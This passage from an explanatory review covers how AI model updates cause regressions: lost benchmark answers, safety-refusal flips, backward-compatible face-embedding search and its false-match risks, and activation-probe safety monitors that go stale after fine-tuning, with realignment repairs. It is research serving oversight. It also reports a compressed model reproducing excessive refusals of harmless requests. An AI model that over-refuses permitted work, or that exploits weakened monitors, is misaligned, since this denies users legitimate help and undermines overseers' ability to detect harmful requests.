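| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

The new model was more accurate overall in 29 of these 30 cells. Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor on MMLU-Pro but missed a quarter of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly. Mistral 0.3 improved by 1.8 points on MATH but missed more than half of the questions its predecessor had got right.

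A conditional rate depends heavily on the old model's accuracy. Qwen 2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and Qwen 3 got 365 of those wrong. That is 29.3% of the old model's correct answers but 12.2% of all questions. Qwen 3 must also have correctly answered about 428 questions that Qwen 2.5 got wrong, since its accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

Lucky guesses inflate the multiple-choice figures. On GPQA the models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give. A new model that also guesses will lose three quarters of the answers the old one guessed right, even though there was no knowledge for the update to destroy. The HumanEval programming rates are uncertain because each is based on only 10 to 17 lost answers.

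### Predicting which answers an update will lose

If a developer could tell in advance which answers were at risk, a person could check them. Sheng and Lu compared two families of warning signs. One uses a single model's outputs, such as the probability it gives to its own answer. The other compares the two versions, on the theory that an answer is at risk if the update changed the model's behaviour a lot on that input. *Likelihood drift*, for instance, measures how much the two models differ in the probability they give to a text that one of them wrote.

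A warning sign can look useful only because it repeats information already in the new model's confidence. To check for this, Sheng and Lu used an *added-value test*. They fitted one simple statistical model to predict lost answers from the new model's confidence alone, and a second from both that confidence and the warning sign. The sign's added value is the second model's improvement in AUROC on cases not used for fitting, where AUROC measures how well lost answers are ranked above retained ones.

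On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, confidence alone reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, and most other signals added little. Comparing the two models' probabilities for each option did add a lot, but only because the test was limited to questions the old model had got right, where any changed answer is wrong.

Confidence was usually enough for the easier mathematics problems as well. On MATH, likelihood drift added 0.055 to 0.079 in three of the five updates and almost nothing in the other two. On the programming tests, likelihood drift helped in most updates and hurt in others. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that these differences reflect the form of the answers. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the model's confidence in it would capture most of the risk, whereas a program written fluently and with high confidence can fail because of one line. No signal was best everywhere,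 and combining several comparison signals rarely beat the best single signal.

On MMLU-Pro, the lost answers were largely ones the old model had been unsure of, but on HumanEval the old model's confidence predicted flips little better than chance.

All these results assume that someone knows which of the old model's answers were right, but an operator usually doesn't. Without that knowledge, confidence was much less useful on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.63. A model also has low confidence on questions that neither version can answer, where there is no correct answer to lose. Likelihood drift held up better in some cases. For example, its AUROC fell only from 0.74 to 0.72 when Llama 3.1 wrote MBPP programs.

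### Falling back on the old model

Sheng and Lu used these signals to try *selective fallback*, in which the operator sends the riskiest requests to the old model and the rest to the new one. They fixed the share sent back at 10% and tested three combinations of update and benchmark:

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired, choosing by confidence | Flips repaired, choosing by comparing versions | Change in accuracy, comparing versions |
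|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 → 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Choosing requests at random would have repaired about 10%, so the signals were usually better than chance at finding flips. But only one of the three combinations became clearly more accurate, by about three programs out of 164. The identity explains why the gain is so small. A request sent back to the old model may be one the new model had fixed, and the better the update, the more such requests there are. In the Llama case, the fallback repaired almost a third of the flips but lost as many corrections.

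The researchers chose the comparison signal for each case after seeing the results, but an operator would have to choose it beforehand, using separate data. The operator would also have to keep the old model running and put every request through both models to compute the comparison signals. Fallback is therefore easiest to justify when a lost answer does much more harm than a correction does good.

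### One answer from each model mixes flips with noise

A language model usually picks its words at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so its answers to the same question can differ. Suppose it answers a question correctly 80% of the time. If it is asked twice, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the first answer is right and the second wrong. That would look like a negative flip even though the model hasn't changed.

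Sheng and Lu avoided random sampling by always taking the most probable next token. This makes each answer reproducible, but it still tests a model's knowledge of each question with only one attempt. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the model can produce a different answer.

The alternative is to ask each question many times. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to each model ten times and compared the shares of right answers. The study covered the updates from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to 3. To decide which changes were real, Cacioli borrowed the *reliable change index*, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether one patient has improved:

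index = (new share right − old share right) ÷ (standard error of the difference)

A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and a value below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

By this standard, answers to 15.3% of all questions improved in the Qwen update and 12.7% deteriorated, while accuracy rose by only 2.8 points. Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at physics, economics and psychology, while Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology. A law firm choosing Qwen 3 for its higher overall score would have got a worse model for legal work.

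The standard is too lenient, however, for questions of medium difficulty. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions in each update, and it was small because the models got most questions either always right or always wrong. In the Llama update, a change of two right answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. But if both models answer a question correctly half the time, chance alone will produce a difference of two or more about half the time. The paper's counts for Llama also conflict, with 426 changed questions among all 2,000 but 591 among a subset of 952.

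The sizes of the Qwen changes are more convincing than the counts. A test that shuffled the version labels could not rule out that the number of questions with worse results was due to chance. But half of the changed questions moved by at least nine answers out of ten, which sampling noise is very unlikely to cause.

Cacioli also checked the usual method, which compares one answer from each model. In the Llama update, it flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them showed no reliable change over ten answers. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Because the standard for reliable change is lenient, the true share of false alarms may be higher than 83 in 329.

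Two simpler precautions need fewer samples. One is to run the old model twice on the same questions to see how many flips to expect from noise. The other is to ask each question twice before the change and twice after it. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), which studied changes to the documents a model consults rather than to the model, counts a flip as *repeat-stable* only when the two answers before the change agree, the two after it agree, and the pairs differ in meaning.

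### Closeness to the old model preserves its mistakes

The methods that prevented the most flips also copied some of the old model's errors. Focal distillation worked best when the new network was trained to imitate the old one on every example, with less weight on those the old one got wrong. The MUSCLE rule worked better when it was applied regardless of whether the old model was right. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter could pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test for this.

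*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) shows the problem in a safety setting. The researchers removed layers from language models to make them smaller, then retrained the smaller models to imitate the originals. One original, a Qwen model, refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones. When the retraining data included safety examples, the smaller model reproduced the excessive refusals. A version retrained without them refused only 6% of harmless requests, but also only 50% of unsafe ones.

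A developer would want neither result, and a flip rate cannot show which is better without a judgement on each kind of answer. Echterhoff and colleagues reasonably argue that familiar mistakes are easier to live with, at least for users who have noticed them and found a way round them. The argument is much weaker for mistakes that users have never noticed or that harm somebody else. Copying the old model makes most sense where people have checked its behaviour and want to keep it.

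### When the lost answer is a refusal

Counting every lost answer equally is a bigger problem in safety. If an update corrects ten quiz answers but makes the model comply with ten dangerous requests it used to refuse, the net change in correct responses is zero. Yet a wrong quiz answer usually affects the person who asked and can often be checked, while complying with a dangerous request can harm other people. Corrections also offset losses less well in safety, because an attacker looks for requests that work and gains from each new one, even if the model has learned to refuse others.

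It is therefore better to count flips towards unsafe behaviour separately and set a limit on them. Zhang set a similar limit on the opposite kind of flip, restricting how many correct answers a model could lose while learning to decline unanswerable questions. With the limit at zero, the model declined 61.9% of those questions, up from 54.6%, and lost no correct answers on the evaluation set. When a loss of 0.5% was allowed on the data used to set the threshold, the model declined 74.1% and lost 8 correct answers. With the default threshold, it declined 92.2% but lost 298. A limit set on one dataset may not hold exactly on another. When 1% was allowed, the actual loss was 1.24%.

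Changes in a model's safety decisions are as noisy as changes in its quiz answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a single unchanged model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature. The model's decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed at least once on 32% of the requests. Some of the apparent change comes from the grader, since the figure was 27% with a different judging model.

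They are also rare, which makes a real increase hard to confirm. *SafeStart* (2026) tested a cheaper way of serving a language model, in which fewer of its internal components work on each token. On plain harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies doubled from 1.27% to 2.54%. Ten replies changed, eight from safe to unsafe and two from unsafe to safe. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 11% of the time. The researchers also reran the original model with the requests in a different order to check for noise.

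A repeat-stable count would not solve this problem, because it leaves out unsafe replies that appear only occasionally. Leaving them out is reasonable for a quiz, where the usual answer matters, but an attacker can keep asking. Suppose the old model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time and the new one 5%. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 18% chance of succeeding against the old model and a 64% chance against the new one. A test that uses only each model's most probable answer could well record a refusal from both and no flip.

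## Image search systems that keep the old model's database

An image search service keeps using an old model's output after retiring the model. It stores an *embedding* of each photo, a list of numbers the model computed from the picture, and searches by comparing embeddings. A new model computes different numbers from the same picture, so the service must either re-process every stored photo or use a new model whose embeddings can be compared with the old ones.

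### Why two models' embeddings do not match

A face model learns to place photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart. Only these relative positions matter in training, so two equally good models can put the same person in unrelated places. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, trained two face models separately and found that they could recognise practically nobody by comparing one model's embeddings with the other's.

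Starting the new model from the old one's weights does not make it compatible with the old database. In *CoReS*, Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on five handwritten digits and then continued its training with a sixth. Its representations of the first five digits shifted to make room for the new one.

Re-processing avoids the mismatch, but large services would have to re-process millions of photos, sometimes billions. It also requires the original photos, which a service may have deleted for privacy reasons. Amazon's Rekognition service stores only embeddings in its face collections, so customers need their own copies of the photos to re-process a collection.

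### The criterion and the test that replaced it

Shen and colleagues define a new model as *backward-compatible* if it meets two conditions for every pair of photos a and b, where d is the distance between two embeddings:

- if a and b show the same person, d(new(a), old(b)) ≤ d(old(a), old(b));
- if they show different people, d(new(a), old(b)) ≥ d(old(a), old(b)).

In other words, when the new model processes the incoming photo and the database keeps the old model's embeddings, photos of the same person are no further apart than before, and photos of different people are no closer.

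Nobody can check every pair in a large database, let alone pairs involving people who have yet to join it. The researchers therefore use a weaker test in practice:

accuracy(new query, old database) > accuracy(old query, old database)

A model can pass this test while making many individual pairs worse, as long as it improves more of them.

### Training against the old classifier

The obvious way to make embeddings compatible is to penalise the new model for moving any photo away from its old position. Shen and colleagues tried this, and it failed almost completely. Their own method uses the old model's *classifier*, the final layer that names the person in a training photo. This layer holds one direction for each person, and the old model learned to place that person's photos near it. The new training loss has two terms:

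new loss = L(new classifier, new embeddings) + λ × L(old classifier, new embeddings)

L is the ordinary classification loss and λ is a weight. The old classifier stays frozen, so the new model can reduce the second term only by placing each person's photos near that person's old direction, where the old embeddings of that person already are. For people who weren't in the old model's training data, the researchers run the old model on their photos and use the average embedding as the direction.

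The researchers trained the old model on images of half the people in a collection of 59,000 celebrities and the new one on images of all of them, then tested both on a benchmark of 3,531 people. In the table, *verification* is the share of same-person pairs the system accepts at a threshold where it wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people. *Search* is the share of people in the database whom it correctly identifies at a threshold where 1% of searches for people outside the database produce a match.

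| Model for the incoming photo | Model for the database | Verification | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 77.9% | 59.3% |
| New, unconstrained | Old | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New, penalised for moving photos | Old | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| New, backward-compatible | Old | 80.6% | 70.7% |
| New, backward-compatible | Same new model | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| New, unconstrained | Same new model | 87.0% | 76.9% |

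The service gets 30% of the possible improvement in verification and 65% of the improvement in search without re-processing any photos. But compatibility lowers the new model's scores. Even if the service later re-processes every photo, the compatible model scores 1.4 points below the unconstrained one in verification and 2.5 points below it in search.

Search accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the share of the database that the researchers had re-processed, so a service could switch to the new model immediately and re-process its archive gradually in the background.

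The method did not always succeed. When the old model had been trained on 90% of the people in the training data, verification against its embeddings fell from 86.6% to 86.3%. In another test, the two models used different types of classification loss, and verification fell from 73.3% to 67.1%. Whether a model passes can also depend on the false match rate the tester allows. The compatible model in the table passes at one in 10,000 but fails at one in 100, where it accepts 95.2% of genuine pairs and the old system accepts 95.4%.

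New training data may also contain entirely different people. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, point out that the old model handles unfamiliar faces less well, which makes an average of its embeddings an unreliable guide. They correct each old embedding using photos of the same person that have similar embeddings under the new model.

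### Fixing the geometry in advance

Services update their models more than once. Shen and colleagues trained a series of three models, each compatible with the one before. When matched against the first model's embeddings, the second model scored 56.3% in verification and the third scored 54.0%, although the third was the better model. Both scored higher than the first model did with its own embeddings (41.5%), but the third was less compatible with those embeddings than the second.

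CoReS avoids this chain by fixing the available positions before the first training run. It uses a *simplex*, a set of points all equally far from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. A space with d dimensions has room for d + 1 such points. The developer creates more corners than there are people in the training data, assigns one to each person and leaves the rest empty. Training then changes only the network, which learns to place each person's photos towards the right corner and away from all the others, including the empty ones. When new people join the training data, the developer assigns them empty corners and keeps the existing assignments unchanged.

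Biondi and colleagues tested the method on face images, updating the model up to nine times. They measured the share of model pairs in which the newer model passed the accuracy test against the older one's embeddings. With four updates, every pair passed. With nine, 58% of the 45 pairs passed, compared with 9% for the method of Shen and colleagues. The two methods had almost the same average verification accuracy.

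The developer has to guess at the start how many corners the service will ever need. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) avoid this guess in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*. A classifier gives each category a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities, which training pushes towards 1 for the right category and 0 for the rest. With three categories, the targets are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the corners of a triangle. Every model trained on the same categories in the same order has the same targets, even if its developer never had access to the earlier models.

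The researchers therefore use the probabilities as the embedding. They subtract the average from each probability, which centres the simplex on zero, and scale the resulting vector to length 1. If the new model has extra categories, they drop the probabilities for those categories before centring so that the result fits the old database. A second version uses the raw scores instead of the probabilities.

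They compared the methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, adding categories with each new model. The table gives the share of model pairs that passed the accuracy test. Its last column gives the average retrieval accuracy over all comparisons in the longest series.

| Method | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | 50 models | Accuracy, 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15.8% |
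| CoReS | 100% | 0% | 12% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Simplex, probabilities | 100% | 90% | 52% | 39% | 19.4% |
| Simplex, raw scores | 100% | 70% | 44% | 36% | 22.7% |

The simplex method lasts longest, but more than 60% of model pairs still fail in a series of 50 models. The results also depend heavily on the data. CoReS passed for none of the ten pairs among five models here, but for all ten in its own test on faces.

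A method can have a high pass rate and still search less accurately than another, because the test compares each method with its own earlier accuracy. On five models trained on ImageNet, the probability version passed for every pair of models and averaged 35.2% accuracy, while AdvBCT, a variant of Shen and colleagues' method, passed for none and averaged 43.9%.

The method also works on some models that nobody trained to be compatible. Ricci and colleagues downloaded five public image classifiers, from AlexNet to the much newer MaxViT, and the probability version passed for all ten pairs on ImageNet. On pictures of places, which were not among the training categories, it passed for nine of the ten pairs, but average accuracy was only 15.9%. Face recognition is closer to this harder case, because most people in a customer's database were not in the training data.

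Each embedding has one number per category, so with 81,000 landmarks it takes up about 318 kilobytes per picture. Keeping only the 256 largest numbers cuts this to 2 kilobytes and barely changes the results. The old and new numbers correspond only if the categories keep their meaning and order.

### How better matching can let in more strangers

A photo library can show its best match and let the user judge. A system that unlocks a door must also decide whether the best match is good enough, usually by accepting any match whose similarity reaches a threshold. Its *false-match rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that it accepts.

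Shen and colleagues' original criterion would protect this rate when the system compares new photos with old embeddings. If no stranger comes closer than before, a system with an unchanged threshold cannot admit any stranger it used to reject. The accuracy test does not protect the rate. Ricci and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method satisfies both conditions, but only on average. False matches come from the rare pairs of strangers who look far more alike than average.

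Suppose a door opens at a similarity of 0.40. Ana is in the database and Ben is not:

| Comparison | Old photo model, old database | New photo model, old database |
|---|---|---|
| Ana with her own stored embedding | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Ana with the most similar other person | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Ben with the most similar other person | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The new model recognises Ana by a wider margin, so it scores at least as well as the old one on a retrieval test. But the door now opens for Ben, who is not in the database, because the system mistakes him for somebody who is. A retrieval test misses this error if every query in it has a right answer in the database.

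Identity checks use very strict thresholds, where small shifts in scores do the most damage. If scores are normally distributed, an upward shift of half a standard deviation raises a false-match rate of one in 10,000 to about seven in 10,000. If the comparisons are also independent, a stranger compared with 1,000 enrolled people then has about a 50% chance of matching at least one of them, up from about 10%.

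Shen and colleagues report verification figures at a fixed false-match rate, but they keep that rate fixed by choosing a new threshold for each combination of models. The figures therefore show how well the new combination can work after recalibration, not what happens at the old threshold.

Evidence from related systems suggests the shift can be large. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared six text-embedding models. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, one model accepted 17.5% of the test pairs and another accepted 84.5%. The share of accepted pairs that were actually similar ranged from 29% to 73%. After the researchers fitted a separate conversion from raw to calibrated scores for each model, that range narrowed to 79% to 86%, which made a common threshold usable. Berlin's conversion of detector scores works on the same principle.

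Preparing the pictures differently can make a threshold invalid even if the model stays the same. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tested thresholds that researchers had reused from earlier face recognition work, where they were supposed to give a false-match rate of 1%. The actual rates were 0.79% to 2.04% on neatly cropped faces and 2.32% to 5.36% on whole pictures. The rates were higher on whole pictures because photos of different people look more alike when they share a background and framing. An update that changes how the service crops faces therefore needs a new threshold too.

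A threshold that is right on average can still be wrong for some groups. *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clothing search in which a threshold that suits coats returns many false matches for T-shirts. Among models that were already accurate, those with fewer retrieval errors tended to perform less consistently across categories at the same threshold. A training penalty on pairs near the decision boundary reduced this variation by up to 55%. The study compared categories rather than successive versions of a model, but it gives operators good reason to check each group's false-match rate after an update that improves overall accuracy.

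### What vendors tell their customers

Two large vendors avoid the problem by not mixing models. Microsoft's *Specify a face recognition model* lists four models, published between 2017 and 2021. Faces can be compared only if the same model processed them. A group of stored faces keeps its original model, so a customer who wants a newer one has to create a new group. Microsoft warns that a threshold meant for one model may give different results with another. It advises customers considering a change to build a group with each model from their own pictures and compare the results.

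Amazon has a similar policy, although Shen and colleagues developed their method there. When AWS updated its face model, existing collections stayed on the previous one (AWS, 2018). According to an answer on its support forum (AWS re:Post, *AWS Rekognition Algorithm Changes*), moving to the latest model is optional and requires the customer to re-process the photos into a new collection.

Keeping the old model preserves the threshold's meaning, but the customer gives up improvements. For example, Microsoft's 2021 model is better at recognising people in surgical masks.

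Neither vendor can choose the threshold for its customers. In its guidance on face matching, AWS gives example similarity thresholds of 95 for checking identities and 80 for sorting family photos. It tells customers to collect representative pairs of pictures, label them and try different thresholds. An outside laboratory, iBeta, tested the service at 95 and found that it rejected at least 99.99988% of non-matching pairs in each of six demographic groups, or at most about one false match per million such pairs. The guidance covers the version current in October 2024, and AWS recommends periodic retesting because a change to the service may alter its output.

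Some software automatically sets the threshold to match the model. In the photo library PhotoPrism, many face settings take their defaults from the model in use. This prevents an old default from being kept by accident after an update, though the new one may not suit the user's pictures.

### Constraining future models or paying to re-process

For a photo library, compatibility is worth its drawbacks because search improves at once, a wrong match does little harm, and the owner can re-process the archive gradually or not at all.

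For identity checks, re-processing is usually the better policy if the original photos exist. The service gets the full accuracy of a model trained without the compatibility constraint, and it has only one threshold to set because it compares new embeddings only with other new embeddings. Re-processing takes a lot of computation, but only once per update. If one machine processes 1,000 photos a second, a billion photos take about 12 days, or just over a day on ten machines. With compatibility, every later model has to accommodate the old embeddings for as long as the service keeps them.

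Those embeddings can also preserve the old model's faults. If the old model confused members of some group with one another, their stored embeddings are still too similar, even if the new model processes the incoming photo well. Ricci and colleagues acknowledge that old embeddings may carry biases forward and that average compatibility scores can hide poor results for part of the population. They suggest that re-processing the stored images may be better after an update meant to correct a bias or remove something the model had learned.

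A service without the original photos has fewer choices. It can keep the old model for existing users, ask them to enrol again, or accept a compatible model.

Even a service that re-processes everything may run a database of old and new embeddings for a while. *PoTAS* (2026) finds that similarities to the old and new embeddings lie on different scales, so the system can rank a worse match above a better one. It proposes aligning the highest similarities of the two kinds, since those decide which match comes first. This correction is designed to fix the ranking, so an identity system would still have to measure the false-match rate separately for each kind of comparison.

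That measurement needs many different people, because even many pairs drawn from a few faces are weak evidence about everyone else. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) gives a rule for setting a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false matches. By its formula, a limit of 1% requires about 400 people in the calibration data, and a limit of one in 10,000 requires about 40,000. A small operator is unlikely to have that many, and would need the vendor to supply calibration data that match the operator's cameras and users.

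## Safety probes after the model beneath them is fine-tuned or compressed

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states while the model processes a request and flags, for example, a request for help with a crime. When a developer updates the model, those internal states change, but the probe still applies the rule it learned from the old ones. A database of image embeddings depends on its model in much the same way, since it is useful only with a model that gives pictures the same embeddings as the old one did.

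### How a probe works

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are its *activations*. To build a probe, an engineer runs labelled prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits a classifier that separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. A *linear* probe computes

score = w · x + b

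where x is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. As Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, explains, the score changes only when the activations move along the direction w. Movement at right angles to w has no effect.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected attempts to get round a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation.

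A probe's weights are defined in the coordinates of one model's activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length. A fine-tuned or quantised model is an easier case because it starts from the original's weights, so its activations may stay close to the original's.

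A simple calculation shows how much movement a probe can tolerate. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts lie 3 standard deviations apart, with the same spread in every direction, and w points from one group to the other. If an update rotates the line between the groups by an angle θ, the gap along w shrinks to 3 × cos θ:

| Rotation | Gap along w | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
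| 0° | 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 2.6 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 45° | 2.1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

### Two models, four monitors and twelve updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models and tested the probes again on the same prompts. There were four kinds of probe, or monitor:

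- *harmfulness* separates harmful requests from harmless ones;
- *personal data* separates text that contains personal information from text that does not;
- *refusal* separates unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process;
- *high stakes* separates serious situations from trivial ones, using artificial prompts built from templates.

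Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation. Another six came from three adapters that Duan trained, one to follow general instructions, one to behave safely and one to remove personal data. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate attachment (LoRA) and merged into the model's weights. The twelfth update was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantised to 4 bits.

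Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five probes for each combination, each on a different sample of the data. That makes 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations, or *cells*. Three quantised versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520 cells.

Before the full run, Duan set two criteria for a stale probe. A *big drop* is a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more. An *operational failure* is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Probes needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update to count, and all of them met that condition.

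| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
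| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation caused big drops in 1.9% of its 840 cells, and fine-tuning in 43% to 54%. Duan suggests that quantisation causes few big drops because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, which seems to preserve the activations too. Fine-tuning does not have to preserve the outputs. The exact cutoff for a big drop matters little. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, quantisation caused big drops in under 7% of cells, and every kind of fine-tuning did so in over 35%.

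The evidence is weaker than the number of cells suggests. The 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from only eight fine-tuned models, counting the merged and unmerged versions of each as one. Merging an adapter barely changes what the model computes, and the two versions failed in almost exactly the same cells. The grid also includes layers that an operator might never choose. The 43% therefore describes Duan's grid and doesn't estimate how likely a monitor in use is to go stale.

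Duan also concludes that fine-tuning a quantised model is especially damaging. The table is weak evidence for this, because the QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, while the LoRA rows are averages over three kinds of data. When Bakker and Louizos trained both types of adapter on the same refusal data, QLoRA did less damage than LoRA about as often as it did more.

### Why some monitors broke more often

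The four monitors went stale at very different rates under the same updates:

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures | Median change in true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
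| Refusal | 0.99 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

These figures include the quantised models, where little changed. Among the fine-tuned models alone, more than 80% of the personal-data cells had a big drop, compared with at most 12% of the refusal cells.

Duan offers two explanations for the weakness of the personal-data monitor. Fine-tuning may displace a narrow feature, such as whether a text contains a phone number, more easily than a broad one like harmfulness, and one of the adapters had learned to rewrite this kind of text. A third reason is that the monitor was weaker to begin with. By the calculation above, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 loses 0.05 after a rotation of about 36°, while one that starts at 0.99 can rotate about 50° before losing as much. The weaker probe also starts closer to 0.70, so a smaller loss brings it to that level.

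The refusal monitor's labels describe the request rather than the model's response, so its stability doesn't show that the model still refuses. Fine-tuning could make a model comply with unsafe requests while the probe still recognised them. An operator has to test the new model's replies to know whether it still refuses.

The last column of the table shows a loss of detection that is barely visible in AUROC. On the high-stakes monitor, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points, even with a new threshold chosen for the new model. The 11.7-point figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, and 1% of those is one or two prompts. Still, an operator who needs a strict threshold could miss many more positive cases even when the probe meets neither criterion for staleness.

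### Evidence that the signal moves

A probe could go stale because the new model no longer represents harmfulness or because it represents it somewhere else. Two studies found that the information was still present after an update. Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Shire and Kim likewise found that refitted probes separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well after an update as before it.

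That does not prove that the same signal had moved, since a retrained probe is free to pick up a different cue. Stronger evidence comes from *realignment*, a repair that keeps the old probe. It works in three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map, A, that turns each new activation into an estimate of the old one.
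3. Apply A to the activations of every later prompt before passing them to the old probe, so that the score becomes w · (Ax) + b.

Nobody has to label prompts as harmful or harmless, and the same map works for every probe at that layer. The operator still needs the old model or activations saved from it.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The probe had not gone stale in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or lifted the probe back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.75 would pass at 0.85. The actual results were much better. The personal-data monitor's AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 from an original 0.855, and realignment returned it to between 0.853 and 0.861.

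Performance got much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs so that the map matched each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt. A random rotation also failed. The repair therefore depends on a real correspondence between the two models' activations, which would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased the signal.

Realignment repairs a probe's ranking of prompts, but Shire and Kim found that it does not reliably restore the false-positive rate at an unchanged threshold. A probe can also misclassify prompts at that threshold even when its ranking never got worse.

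### Predicting which probes to recheck

Duan also trained a statistical model to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only facts available before the updated model is tested. These include the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two groups of activations lie. Duan compared this model with a lookup table of average losses, such as the average for a given update and layer.

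To test whether the predictions held in new situations, Duan left out one group of cells at a time, trained on the rest, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted order and the real one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
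| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

An operator who can recheck 30% of the cells would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops by following the predictor than by following the rankings Duan compared it to. The gain was smallest for an unfamiliar model, which is what most operators who might adopt the method would have. Duan had only two models to learn from.

Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to check first, not to replace checking. An operator with one probe and a few hundred labelled prompts has little use for it, because running those prompts through the new model is quick. The predictor is more useful to a company that hosts thousands of customers' fine-tuned models.

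### Studies that found less damage

Tsatsos found that probes lost almost no accuracy after the underlying models underwent much heavier training. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each with a probe trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming. Each probe was then applied, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: the developer's own chat model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

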